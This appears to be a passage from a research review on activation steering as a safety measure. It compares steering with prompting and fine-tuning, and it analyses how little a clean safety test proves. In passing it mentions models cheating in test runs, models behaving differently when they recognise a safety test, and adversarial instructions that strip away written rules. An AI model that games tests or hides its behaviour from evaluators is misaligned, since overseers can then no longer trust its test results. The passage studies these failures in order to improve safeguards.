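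A fuller version, *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (Glass, Tucker and colleagues, 2026), reports that training on example answers removed 69% of the refusal edit's effect on average, whereas training with rewards based on human preferences removed only 2%. Neither kind of training reversed the edit itself, undoing on average only 0.4% of the change to the weights.

The workshop paper suggests that the models developed other pathways around the edit, much as some models compensate for a missing attention head. Someone who inspected the weights would find the edit almost intact and could wrongly conclude that it still worked. In this experiment the models regained their refusals, which is good for safety, but the same process could weaken a protective edit if the new training data conflicted with it. A vector added at run time carries a related risk because it was derived from the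 model's activity before further training changed the model. Both methods need new behavioural tests after each round of training.

### Prompting and fine-tuning as alternatives

Steering has to be better than simpler methods in some way to be worth these risks. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared methods for making two Gemma 2 models bring a given concept into their answers, using 500 concepts at each of four layers. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for the concept, for relevance to the request and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a zero on any of them makes the whole score zero. For most methods, the researchers also measured how well they detected a concept in existing text, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect:

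| Method | Control (0 to 2) | Detection (0.5 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| Best fine-tuning method | 0.741 | – |
| Best steering method, with a trained vector | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference of averages | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE latents | 0.165 | 0.695 |

Vectors computed as an ordinary difference of averages were among the best methods for detecting a behaviour but among the weaker ones for controlling it. This result favours using such vectors to monitor for the behaviour and using another method to respond when it is detected.

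Steering has improved since then. Heyman and Vandeputte's adjusted edits beat prompting on two parts of AxBench, scoring 0.871 to 0.731 on one and 1.120 to 1.075 on the other. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) selected and labelled SAE latents more carefully, and the latents then performed nearly as well as one of the fine-tuning methods. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) reports that steering only the first few tokens, sometimes just one, often keeps much of the effect and does less damage to general ability.

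Prompting still looks more reliable than steering. In *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026), steering matched or beat prompting on broad goals but fell further behind as the goals became more specific. Steering didn't consistently beat prompting on formatting instructions in Heyman and Vandeputte's tests either. When they used an adjusted edit at one layer alongside the prompt, accuracy rose from 62–86%, depending on the model, to 83–93%, with some loss of coherence.

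None of these benchmarks measures protection against an adversary, where steering might have an advantage. A user can try to persuade a model to ignore a written rule but can't directly switch off a steering vector. In Meek and colleagues' tests, adding an adversarial instruction to the user's message removed most of the benefit of written rules. They didn't test the steered models with the same instruction, so their results don't show whether steering would have been more resistant. The user's message still affects the activations the vector acts on, and Goyal and Daumé's results show how much that can matter. Fine-tuning doesn't need an edit at run time, but later training can weaken its protections too.

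### How little a clean test proves

Suppose that a steered model passes 300 safety tests without a single failure. If each test independently has a chance p of failing, the chance of no failures in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still compatible with this result at 95% confidence satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n. For 300 tests, it is 0.99%. The true rate may be far lower, but the tests can't show that.

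At a million requests a day, a rate of 1% would mean 10,000 failures. Most requests give a safeguard nothing to do, however, so the last column assumes that only one in 1,000 needs it:

| Tests with no failures | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures a day if all million requests need the safeguard | Failures a day if one in 1,000 does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% | 49,000 | 49 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 10,000 | 10 |
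| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 1 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 | 0.001 |

The tests must use requests that need the safeguard, because three thousand polite questions about cooking don't show how steering handles harmful requests. Ten failures a day might be tolerable if the model flatters users, but not if it helps them with a weapon.

The first row applies to Meek's strictest caps, which had no cheating in 60 runs (30 problems, each attempted twice). If both attempts at a problem always had the same result, there would be only 30 independent tests, and the limit would rise to 9.5%.

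Choosing the best of many settings weakens the evidence that an edit is reliable. An edit with a true failure rate of 1% has a 4.9% chance of passing all 300 tests in a set. If a developer tries 20 settings with that failure rate, each on a separate set of 300 tests, the chance that at least one passes every test is 1 − (1 − 0.049)²⁰, or about 63%. The developer should therefore test the chosen setting again on new examples.

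More tests of the same kind won't reveal a failure that occurs only on other inputs. Imagine that a safeguard fails on 0.1% of ordinary harmful requests and on half of adversarial ones, which make up 1% of the harmful requests it receives. The overall failure rate is

0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.6%

More than four fifths of the failures come from the adversarial requests. A test with 300 ordinary requests would still have a 74% chance of finding no failures. The gap between test results and failures in use could be wider if the model behaves differently when it recognises a safety test, or if the steering stops working late in a long answer, which a short test would miss.

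Attackers also differ from a random sample because they can keep trying and share any prompt that works. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, someone who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

A second safeguard helps most if it fails on different inputs. Two safeguards that each fail on 1% of requests would fail together on 0.01% if their failures were independent, but on 0.5% if the second failed on half the requests that defeat the first. A steering vector and the same model's refusal behavior may well share weaknesses, so a separate program that checks the output is probably a better second safeguard. *PERSONA* recommends filtering outputs when people deploy persona vectors, and Meek and colleagues want protections during both training and use.

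### Matching the evidence to the use

The same edit can be good enough for one purpose and unsafe for another. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) argues for treating persona vectors as a map of what training has encouraged or discouraged in a model, rather than as controls for its behavior. Even a flawed map can lead a researcher to a useful experiment. An evaluator needs more reliability, because a failed edit can make a dangerous model look safe. A developer with no other protection needs the most reliability, and no edit tested so far has come close to that level.

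| Evidence | Research probe | Aid to evaluation | Sole safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effects on individual inputs | Needed | Needed | Needed, including rare and reworded requests |
| Comparison with unrelated vectors of the same length | Needed | Needed, with many vectors | Useful for choosing the edit |
| Evidence of the intended route | Needed for claims about how the model works | Needed, to show that the edit removes recognition of the test and not just talk of it | Useful, since an unintended route may fail in new settings |
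| General ability and related behaviour | Enough to rule out general damage | Needed, so that damage doesn't pass for misbehaviour | Needed, on several safety benchmarks |
| Adversarial prompts | Only for claims about attacks | Needed if the evaluation includes attacks | Needed, from attackers who know about the edit |
| Long conversations and other languages | Only for claims about them | Needed where the evaluation uses them | Needed wherever the model is available |
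| New tests after further training | Needed before applying the finding to the new model | Needed for each new model | Needed before each release |
| Number of tests | Enough to tell the effect from chance | Enough to detect the smallest change that would alter the verdict | About three divided by the highest acceptable failure rate, with no failures, for each kind of risky request |
| Reasonable decision now | Use it, and check the result another way | Use it beside unsteered and realistic tests, and don't treat good behaviour as proof of safety | Don't rely on it; use it only with other safeguards |
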